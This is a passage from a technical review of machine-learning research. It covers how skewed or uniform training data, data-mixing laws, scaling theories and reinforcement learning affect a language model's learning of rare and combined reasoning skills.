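Kaifeng Lyu co-wrote both this paper and the one by Wang and colleagues, which found that skewed training beats uniform training. The two papers' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Medvedev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better training mix | Power law | 70% power law, 30% uniform |
| Worse training mix | Uniform | Power law alone |
| Test mix | Balanced | Power law with a flattened head |
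| Intermediate steps | Hidden in three tasks, written in the school maths | Written |
| Single-skill examples | In the questions about people and one version of the permutation task | In the better mix only |
| Number of skills | 20 to about 210 | 100,000 |
| Steps per problem | 2 to 8 | 10 to 50 |

The better mix is still skewed in both papers, so neither shows that purely uniform data are best for composition. Even with 30% uniform data, the most common of the 100,000 skills appears, by a rough estimate, more than a thousand times as often as the rarest.

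The choice of test mix can't explain why one paper favours more skewed training data and the other favours flatter data. If only the test mix mattered, training on a similar mix should work better. Instead, one paper found that skewed training did better on a balanced test, and the other found that flatter training did better on a skewed test.

A more likely explanation is that the models faced different obstacles. Flattening helps a model that is learning steadily but hasn't seen enough of the rare items, while skew helps a model that is stuck on a plateau at the start of training, because the frequent items get it learning. This is inferred from the two sets of results, and neither paper tests it directly.

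In the permutation task, even rare skills appeared often enough, but the model received no signal about individual steps and never started learning from uniform data. With 100,000 skills and written steps, by contrast, the training text gave the correct result of every step, so the model could learn one skill without knowing the others. But the rarest skills hardly ever appeared.

The slow final stage of the permutation experiment, when rare permutations slowed learning, also fits this explanation. If coverage had become the limit by then, switching to uniform data should speed up the rest of training. Zucchet and colleagues found that a similar switch helped with invented biographies.

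The results on school maths problems are harder to explain this way, because the model learned faster from skewed data even though the solutions included written steps. If written steps were enough to remove the initial difficulty of learning, uniform data should have done at least as well.

One possible reason is that each written step is hard on its own. A step may multiply a running total by a new number and reduce the result modulo 211. Each operation has 44,521 possible pairs of numbers, and the model has to give each result directly. Charton and Kempe's models had trouble starting to learn a similar one-step task, multiplication modulo 67, when they saw each example only once. By contrast, a step in the experiment with 100,000 skills only requires looking up one stored digit.

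The school maths model also probably saw even the rare numbers often enough. With about 210 numbers at α = 1, the rarest comes up about once in 1,250 draws, so uniform data would have added little.

The school maths result therefore rules out the simple idea that skew helps when steps are hidden and flattening helps when they are written out. The obstacle explanation can be right only if a single written step can be hard to start learning, which Wang and colleagues did not test. An experiment could check this by varying the number of skills and the difficulty of each step, while keeping the steps written and the test balanced. If the explanation is right, skew should help most when there are a few difficult skills, and uniform data should help most when there are many easy ones.

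### Learning to do without the written steps

Written steps can also help a model learn to answer directly. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers on full solutions, then gradually removed the intermediate steps from the training examples. They call the result internalisation because the model ends up doing internally what it used to write out.

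In one set of tasks, the model had to add 15 to 25 numbers, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Another task combined permutations of three objects. Models trained only on final answers failed, and those trained on written steps succeeded. Many of the models whose written steps were gradually removed also reached more than 95% accuracy, without writing anything before the answer.

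The training inputs were uniform throughout, so a model can get past the initial difficulty of a task with hidden steps without skewed data. A developer who has worked solutions might be able to use internalisation to train a model that answers directly, while keeping the coverage of uniform data. But the experiments used small sets of inputs, so they don't show whether this would work with a long tail of skills.

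Internalisation succeeded more often in wide networks than in deep ones with the same number of parameters, and some models succeeded with a single layer. This suggests that the models don't simply carry out one written step per layer.

However, when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the training inputs, internalised models became less accurate as the researchers removed more steps, while models that wrote out their steps lost little or no accuracy. This would matter to a developer who deliberately trains on a different mix from the one in the test.

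Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that the method works for parities, the products of hidden bits from the previous section. In their proof, a simplified one-layer transformer first learns to compute a parity step by step, then learns to compute it directly. The number of examples needed at each stage grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits.

The gradual schedule may not be necessary, since a fixed mixture of examples with few and many written steps also worked in further experiments. Each example included a hint about how long the solution should be, and the same model learned both to answer directly and to write out every step.

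### Mixing laws for ordinary text

Developers can rarely control how often a single fact or skill appears in ordinary text. They usually choose how much of the training data comes from each domain, such as code, books or web pages. Researchers fit formulas, called data-mixing laws, to the results of small training runs and use them to predict which mix will work best for a larger model.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted such laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The training mix enters their simpler law through the term

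1 / Σ C_i h_i^(γ_i)

where h_i is domain i's share of the training text, and C_i and γ_i are fitted numbers. Separate terms account for model size and the amount of text, so the best mix is the same at every scale. In a second version, the mix also affects how much the model gains from more parameters and more text, so the best mix changes with scale.

The second law fitted the small models better. But on the larger models, the simpler law predicted the loss more accurately for books, GitHub code and two collections of web text, so it is unclear how much the best mix changes as models grow.

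*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a reason why the best training mix differs from the target mix, which weights domains by how much the developer cares about performance on each. The paper assumes that domains share common skills but have separate rare ones, and that a model has limited capacity, so it learns the skills that lower its training loss most. If capacity were the only limit, the best training mix would equal the target mix, because any other mix would make the model use capacity on the wrong skills.

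This result changes when data are limited, because each domain then has an additional error proportional to 1/(D h_i)^a, where D is the total amount of training text and a is a learning-curve exponent for that domain. This error has the same form as the one in the exam example, and it moves the best mix towards domains that are harder to learn, which aren't necessarily the rare ones.

Dai and Zheng compared these formulas with the results of 64 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different mix of 17 domains. The formula based on capacity alone had an average error of 2.06% on mixes it hadn't been fitted to. Adding the data term reduced the error to 1.53%. The simpler law from Shukor and colleagues had an error of 2.21%.

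The formula also implies that as the amount of text grows and the model stays the same size, the data term shrinks and the best mix moves back towards the target. A small model trained on a lot of text may gain little from a flatter mix, because storing more rare items would leave it less room for common ones.

A developer who raises a rare domain's share may also run out of new text and have to repeat the text they have. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this problem in more than 2,000 training runs. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German text with plentiful English text and measured the loss on German.

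The best number of passes over the German text reached 15 to 20, well above the roughly four that Muennighoff and colleagues found nearly harmless when repeating a whole corpus, probably because the fresh English text limits overfitting. With 50 million German tokens, the best German share at the end of training was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as much text in total, so both made roughly 20 passes over the German.

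To describe the falling value of repetition, Sedova and colleagues treat r passes over U different tokens as equivalent to

U × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

tokens of fresh text, where r₁ is a fitted number. The first few repeats count almost in full, but further repeats add less and less, and the total never exceeds (1 + r₁)U. The formula doesn't include overfitting, which eventually raised the German loss when the share was too high. The recommended number of passes is also best only for German, since the measure ignores any harm to the model's English.

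Broadening the rare category can work better than repeating its documents. In another experiment, the researchers ranked web documents by quality and varied how many they treated as the scarce, high-quality set. After 30 billion tokens of training, a set drawn from the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33 on high-quality text, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%, which had to be repeated far more often.

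## Whether reasoning skills in language models have a long tail

The experiments on skewed skills apply to ordinary training only if ordinary text has a similar skew. There is little doubt that it does for facts, but for reasoning this is still a hypothesis. It assumes that reasoning breaks down into separate skills, and that text requires a few of them constantly and most of them rarely. Much of the evidence is indirect, coming from how a model's loss falls as the model or its training data grows.

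### The quantization model

Loss usually falls smoothly with scale, roughly as a power law, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains both patterns by supposing that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed quanta first.

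Suppose that a share p_k of all predictions requires quantum k, and that p_k is proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1. (The paper writes this exponent as α + 1.) If the lack of a quantum always costs the same extra loss, then a model with the first n quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

avoidable loss ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ 1/n^(α−1)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and its loss falls as 1/N^(α−1). For data, suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. This is the seen-once model with a higher threshold, so the loss falls at the same rate as in that model, 1/D^(1−1/α) for D training examples. At α = 1.5, ten times as many parameters remove 68% of the avoidable loss, and ten times as much data removes 54%.

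Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that meets these assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, each asking for the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100, and the subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 1.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. So a long tail of separate skills can produce a smooth power law, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does so in language models.

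Other researchers have found the quantization model useful but incomplete. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why a larger model gains less when text is scarce, since repeating the same corpus adds no new rare skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The model assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, as under plain gradient descent. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes instead that, with an optimiser like sign descent, the time to learn the first n skills grows only in proportion to n. Both versions wrongly predict that at α = 1 a larger model brings no improvement.

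### What the clustering found

To look for quanta in a real language model, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and correctly. They reasoned that predictions that depend on the same parameters probably use the same skill, so they computed the gradient for each token and grouped tokens with similar gradients.

Many of the groups made sense. One contained the next number in a sequence, such as a numbered list, although the numbers differed. Most groups, however, contained a single token that the model predicted for a consistent reason.

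If the sizes of these groups reflect how often each quantum is needed to predict text, they should follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues had measured how loss fell with size across six Pythia models, which implied an α of about 1.08. Between the 100th and the 1,000th largest group, the sizes followed an exponent of about 1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this method at 0.2 or more, so the two numbers are compatible. But if the list of quanta has no end, the formulas above give very different tails for exponents within that range.

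| Zipf exponent | Predictions that need a quantum outside the million most common | Avoidable loss removed by ten times as many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 56% | 9% |
| 1.083 (from the loss curve) | 30% | 17% |
| 1.24 (from the groups) | 3% | 42% |
| 1.44 | 0.2% | 64% |

The result is therefore weak support for a power law and almost no evidence of how heavy the tail is. The researchers also chose only tokens that a model with 19 million parameters (not counting its embeddings) already predicted well, so the sample could not include skills too rare for that model to learn, which are the part of the tail that matters most here.

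A more basic problem for the debate about reasoning is that a quantum can be either a module that retrieves a fact or one that implements an algorithm. Facts have a long tail, so the group sizes could follow a power law even if text drew on only a few dozen kinds of reasoning, all of them common.

The assumption of separate pieces is also uncertain. When Michaud and colleagues followed single tokens across models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, and acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also say that quanta may depend on one another, although their model treats them as independent. If quanta were independent, common skills could not help a model learn rare ones, and the main argument for skewed training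 would fail. The quantization model therefore provides the long tail that this argument needs, but not the transfer between skills.

### Combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes the opposite assumption, that understanding any passage takes several skills at once. Each short piece of text requires k skills drawn independently at random, and multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood it. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about the pieces that require that skill.

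The theory assumes that loss falls with scale. A lower loss means the model fails on fewer pieces of text. Since each piece draws on a random set of skills, only a small share of skills can have a high failure rate, whichever pieces the model fails on. In one illustration, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most 16%.

The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. Joining two pieces of text doubles both the number of skills required and the model's chances to fail. A model with half the excess loss (the loss above the unavoidable minimum) therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the original model had for single skills. Arora and Goyal assume that making the model and its data ten times larger halves the excess loss. On that assumption, a hundredfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a thousandfold increase extends it to groups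 of eight.

Most of those groups cannot have appeared in training. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ordered groups of eight, while a large corpus might contain 10^13 tokens. If the theory holds, a model does not need examples of every combination, and a rare combination of familiar skills is much less of a problem than a rare fact.

The guarantee is weaker for rare skills. When some skills are more common than others, the theorem weights each skill by its frequency, so a model can satisfy it while failing on much of the tail. With 10,000 skills at α = 1, the rarest 6,200 or so together account for a tenth of all uses, so a model could fail on every one of them and still meet a guarantee that covers 90% of uses. Arora and Goyal note that models should become competent sooner at frequent skills and at combinations that contain them.

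Their result also requires skills to be mixed at random within each kind of text, such as news or mathematics. People don't choose skills at random when they write, and a combination that is rare because it makes little sense may be hard for reasons the theory doesn't cover. The theory doesn't describe how training works either, so it can't show whether a flatter mix would help.

### Power laws from grammar

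The strongest challenge to the quantization model is that the structure of language can produce a power law even if no skill is rarer than any other. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) shows this with artificial grammars. Each grammar replaces a starting label with a short group of symbols, replaces each of those with another group, and continues until it produces tokens. Real sentences divide into phrases, and phrases into words, in a loosely similar way. Each symbol has several possible replacements, called rules. The researchers made the rule probabilities at one level follow a power law and kept those at the other levels uniform.

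They gave networks two tasks. In the first, classification, a network saw the whole string and had to identify the label it came from. When all the rules were equally common, the error stayed high until there was enough data to learn all of them, and then fell sharply. When some rules were more common than others, the error fell gradually after an initial delay, as 1/P^(1−1/α) for P training examples, which is the rate in the quantization model.

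In the second task, a transformer had to predict the last token of a string from the others, which is closer to what language models do. Skew had no effect on the overall rate at which the loss fell with more data. The model first learned to use the nearest tokens, then larger groups of tokens farther away, one level of the hierarchy at a time. The main experiment had 32 symbols at each level and eight rules for each symbol. Learning each further level takes about 8², or 64, times as much data, because distant tokens are only faintly correlated with the last one. Each level learned reduces the remaining avoidable loss to about 8/32, or a quarter. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, this loss falls as 1/P^(1/3), where P is the amount of training data. The measured curves followed this rate for every skew tested, from equally common rules to a single rule that each symbol always used.

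Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart find that a model still needs more data to learn rare rules and can't deduce them from common ones. Skew changes the loss curve's local details and the final loss it approaches, but not how fast it approaches that loss.

Their formula also implies a benefit of skew that the paper does not discuss. The data needed to learn a rule beyond the first level is inversely proportional to the product of the rule's frequency and the chance that two draws pick the same rule. Skew raises that chance, which also governed the first training step in the task with hidden signs. With eight rules at α = 1.5, the most common rule needs about a tenth as much data as under uniform frequencies. The rarest needs about twice as much, although it appears less than a fifth as often. With 1,000 rules, the formula implies that even the rarest would need less than half as much data as under uniform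 frequencies. These figures come from the theory, and the published experiments did not test them.

These grammars are much more regular than natural language. Every string has a tree of the same shape, and no rule depends on context. But a follow-up study, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to real text. It uses two measurements of the text to predict how fast loss falls as training data grows. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The other is how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The prediction has no adjustable numbers, yet it closely matched the curves of models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia.

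Neither measurement involves a list of skills or their frequencies. Reasoning skills may still have a long tail, but a power law in the loss is poor evidence of one, because correlations that fade with distance would produce the same curve.

### Steps beneath the smooth curve

Part of the quantization model holds in large training runs. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training, and then levelled off again.

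The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took the middle of the drop as the token's learning time. The drops had similar shapes, and a given token's loss tended to drop at about the same time in runs with different random seeds. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer learned later. The researchers used these times and one average shape to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell, whether they varied training time, the amount of data or model size.

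This is much better evidence for stepwise learning than the earlier clustering, though the method is somewhat biased towards that conclusion. Fitting a curve with a single step will produce one main drop even when the loss on a token falls several times, as it did for most of the tokens Michaud and colleagues examined. A step in the loss on a token also doesn't by itself identify a skill, since one new skill could lower the loss on thousands of tokens, and one token may depend on several skills.

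Late learning also has more than one possible cause. Models learned rare tokens later than common ones, as expected from a long tail, but they also learned tokens later if predicting them required a longer context, as expected from the grammar results. They learned books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics, and finally explicit reasoning, question answering and code. Models may learn reasoning late because its skills are rare, because it depends on distant tokens, or because it is simply difficult.

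An experiment on arithmetic shows that a model can learn some skills later than others just because they are harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer to evaluate expressions modulo 23, with lengths from 1 to 10 equally common. The model learned the expressions in order of length, from shortest to longest. The average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. So researchers can't infer how common a skill is directly from when a model learns it.

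Learning times may still be useful for choosing data. In one run, the researchers gave more weight to passages with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and trained on that mix from step 2,000. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix, although training loss was on course to level off at a higher value. A second method, which kept updating the mix during training, gave a speed-up of about 12%. Both methods choose material that the model is ready to learn, which may be common at one stage and rare at another. These results are another reason to doubt that one fixed degree of skew is best throughout training.

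### The order in which skills appear

Tests of recognisable skills give similar results. Liu, Sun and colleagues (*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026) tested saved copies of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

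Different models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in much the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

The study did not measure how often the training text used each skill, so it can't separate frequency from difficulty. One comparison suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary language, while Crystal, a model from the same project, was trained on a mix with much more code. Their orders had a correlation of 0.87. If frequency alone set the order, such a large change in the mix should have changed the order more, unless the two mixes use these skills at similar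 relative rates.

In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. They learned it before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. Liu, Sun and colleagues could also predict a model's progress on a combined task from its progress on tasks that it represented in a similar way internally. When they used only simple tasks to make the prediction, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combined tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps a general ability to chain operations. A model could learn that ability from common combinations and then use it on rare ones.

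### Rare numbers and rare answers

The most direct evidence that frequency affects reasoning comes from tests of finished models. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, 2022) counted how often numbers appear in a public training corpus and gave arithmetic problems to models trained on it. The models were more accurate when a problem used common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

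Those models had clearly not learned multiplication as a general procedure. But these tests compared rare and common numbers within the same operation, so they didn't test rare operations. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which may make some problems easier regardless of how often the numbers appear in the training data.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect for answers in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. The procedure was again identical, so a program that carried it out letter by letter would have scored the same on both.

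The same study also varied the task. Models did better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a nearly identical calculation with no everyday use. The second calculation comes closer to a rare operation, but it is still a multiplication and an addition, with an unusual pair of numbers.

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated these tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text, so reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so this result can't show how large the effect is now.

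### Documents that show a procedure

If a model learned to reason by storing solved problems, it would have to see each problem enough times in training, as it does with each fact. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by estimating which training documents most affected a model's answers. They used two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the models' training text.

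For factual questions, the influential documents often stated the answer, and different questions depended on mostly different documents. For simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line, many of the influential documents showed how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or code, and few contained the answer or the intermediate results. A document that influenced the answer to one problem often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same type.

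A reasoning problem that is rare in the training data may still depend on a common procedure. Every document that shows how to find a slope can count as an exposure for a slope problem with unusual numbers, whereas a question about an obscure person may have only a few relevant documents.

The study estimated influence with an approximation, because retraining a model without each document would take far too much computation, and it covered only a small sample of the training text. It also used easy and common types of mathematics. It therefore doesn't show how well a model can use a procedure that only a handful of documents explain.

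### Three senses of a rare skill

A skill can be rare in three ways. The operation may be rare, as with a proof technique that few texts use. The input to a common operation may be rare, as when a model multiplies two unusual numbers. Or the combination may be rare, even though each operation in it is common.

The evidence for a long tail is strongest for rare inputs. Numbers and words are easy to count, their frequencies are known to be skewed, and several generations of models have been more accurate on the common ones. These inputs behave partly like facts and partly like skills. A model that has learned a general procedure doesn't need separate practice on each number, but the gaps in accuracy show that models have often not fully learned one.

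Rare combinations of skills certainly exist, and they don't require a long tail of skills, because any particular sequence of several steps is rare even when all skills are equally common. It is uncertain how much their rarity matters. Arora and Goyal's theory implies that models should handle many combinations they have never seen, but the small transformers that Pruthi and colleagues trained mostly failed on sequences whose overall effect was new.

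The evidence is weakest for rare operations, the most natural reading of "a long tail of reasoning skills". No study has shown that the frequencies of reasoning operations follow a power law, or measured its exponent, although some specialised techniques are surely rare. The loss curves have another explanation, the clusters mix facts with skills, and the learning times reflect difficulty as well as rarity.

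This affects which of the experiments on composition best resemble real text. Wang and colleagues skewed the operations in the permutation task, which models learned only with skewed data. In the arithmetic and school maths tasks, they effectively skewed the numbers, which is the kind of rarity researchers have actually observed. Skew helped less in those tasks.

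## Rare skills in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions token by token, so how often a skill appears matters much as it does in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The developer still chooses the problems, but the model usually learns from a problem only if some of its answers are correct. How much useful practice the model gets on a skill therefore depends on how often the skill appears and how often the model already succeeds at it.

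### Why a skill that almost always fails gets little signal

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, which score 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the others less likely. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, every score equals the average and the update is zero.

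If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of G answers is

1 − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | At least one success in 8 answers | At least one success in 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

GRPO partly compensates for rare successes by giving them more weight. A single correct answer among eight gets a weight of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. But *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives an upper limit on the average update size that is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 1%, this limit is a fifth of its value at 50%. *POPE* (2026) reports that training on problems with a success rate near zero stalls even with larger batches or longer runs.

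A low success rate makes the effect of low frequency worse. Suppose one problem in 1,000 needs a certain skill and the model solves such problems 1% of the time. With eight attempts at each problem, only about one problem in 13,000 gives a useful signal for that skill. Raising the success rate to 10% would help about as much as making those problems seven times as common.

Common skills can help here, as they did in the pretraining experiments. Suppose a model gets a rare step right 10% of the time and a common step right 95% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently. A problem with one rare step and three common ones then produces at least one success in about half of all groups of eight attempts. A problem with four rare steps does so in one group in 1,250.

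### How earlier training sets the starting point

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting success rate matters. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation and gave no credit for near misses.

| Model | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
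| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting rates, but Qwen3-1.7B's low starting rate probably held it back. When fine-tuning first raised that rate to 14%, the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 98.7%.

Partial credit can make a rarely solved problem much easier to learn. Clay and colleagues also trained a model on a single competition problem that it solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10%, while also rewarding correct intermediate steps raised it to 92%. However, they designed the step rewards for that one problem, and accurate step rewards are much harder to provide for thousands.

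A skill's frequency in pretraining affects whether reinforcement learning can improve it later. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on school-style maths problems set in two kinds of story, a common kind whose problems required 2 to 20 operations and a rare kind whose problems required only two. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models equally on both kinds, at every length. When the rare kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. At 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems, at least when allowed 128 attempts. One per cent of a 10-billion-token corpus is still about 100 million tokens, so this kind of story was rare only relative to the common one.

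Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to use a rare skill it has already learned. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Some training examples included every intermediate product, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the long method from the worked examples but used it only as often as it appeared in the training data. When they gave only the answer, they did no better than guessing.

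When the models always output the most likely next token, they used the long method only if it made up more than about a third of the examples. The first token of a long solution matches half of the short answers, so the second token determines whether the model stops or continues. If a share q of the examples are long, continuing is more likely than stopping only when q > (1 − q)/2, or q > 1/3.

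When long solutions made up 25% of the training data, these models did no better than chance after pretraining on more than ten million sequences, but brief reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%. Long solutions are nearly always correct and short ones are correct half the time, so training only on correct answers doubles the odds of a long solution in each round. By this reasoning, a method used in 1% of answers passes the one-third threshold after six rounds, and one used in 0.1% passes it after nine. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic rate for a simplified model. The result depends on the model having learned the rare method well, and reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it began too early in pretraining.

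### Practising skills separately

In several studies, rewarding a model for single skills did little for problems that combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved accuracy on these mixed sequences and maintained or improved it on single operations.

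Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using 24 functions that transform strings of text. They fine-tuned a model on worked solutions that combined three functions and tested it on new combinations of four. The model scored 4.8% after fine-tuning alone. Adding 300 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score to 14.8% when the training used single functions and to 42.6% when it used combinations of three.

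They then removed eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, although the model had seen all of them in fine-tuning. Accuracy fell on problems that used the missing functions. Adding these functions back as isolated exercises did not restore accuracy on longer combinations, but adding combinations that contained them restored much of it. Developers who want a model to practice a rare skill more may therefore need to add problems that combine it with other skills. Single-skill examples did help in the earlier experiment with 100,000 skills, but they supplemented a training set that was mostly combinations.

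Reinforcement learning also did not fully make up for skills missing from fine-tuning. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues left four of the 24 functions out of the fine-tuning data but included all of them in reinforcement learning. The final model solved 36% of new three-function problems, compared with 55% when fine-tuning had covered every function.

### Whether reinforcement learning can create combinations

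The studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning on combined problems can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that it can. The two skills they tested were recalling invented facts from training and using new facts supplied in the question. A combined question might name a company's chief editor and ask for the occupation of that editor's business partner, which the model has to recall from training.

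The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model either on the two skills separately or on combined questions. These are the results on combined questions before any reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning data | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

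Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy, on all three tests, of the model that knew both skills. Models that had learned only one skill improved much less. Models fine-tuned on a small set of combined questions also improved much less, even though they started from about the same accuracy as the model that knew both skills.

Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 512 attempts per question to check whether the model had merely become more consistent. Even then, the model that had learned the skills separately did worse before reinforcement learning than after it. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning created a new ability. The result is good evidence of a large change, but the ability may already have existed in a very weak form. A method that the original model used once in 10,000 attempts would appear in only about 5% of sets of 512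 attempts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached the opposite conclusion using arithmetic modulo 11 written in scrambled symbols. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to carry out a series of operations and to work backwards from a result to an unknown starting number. Combined problems chained several of these tasks, using the answer to one in the next. When fine-tuning included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with the finding by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it has already learned.

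The starting success rate may explain much of the disagreement. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained on separate skills already solved about a quarter to a third of combined questions. If it had a 24% chance of solving each question, 89% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one correct answer. The arithmetic model may have solved too few three-part problems to get any signal. The two sets of "single skills" also differ in how closely they resemble the combined task. Each skill in the questions about people already required following a chain of two to five relations, so the model mainly had to learn to switch between memory and the supplied text.

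Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report an intermediate case in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown puzzle, which involves combining given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from training, including its four-number extensions, but the model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns. Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught it when to use them. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the model also solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

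Researchers also disagree about what the fine-tuning stage should contain. Cheng and colleagues got better results after reinforcement learning when fine-tuning covered separate skills, at least on unfamiliar relations, whereas Kong and colleagues got better results when it covered combinations of skills. This may be partly because the training data for the two stages overlapped to different degrees. Kong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped least when fine-tuning had already covered all its combinations, and most when the two stages shared none. Cheng and colleagues split one pool of combined questions between the stages, so both stages probably contained many of the same chains of relations.

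### Problems the model always solves

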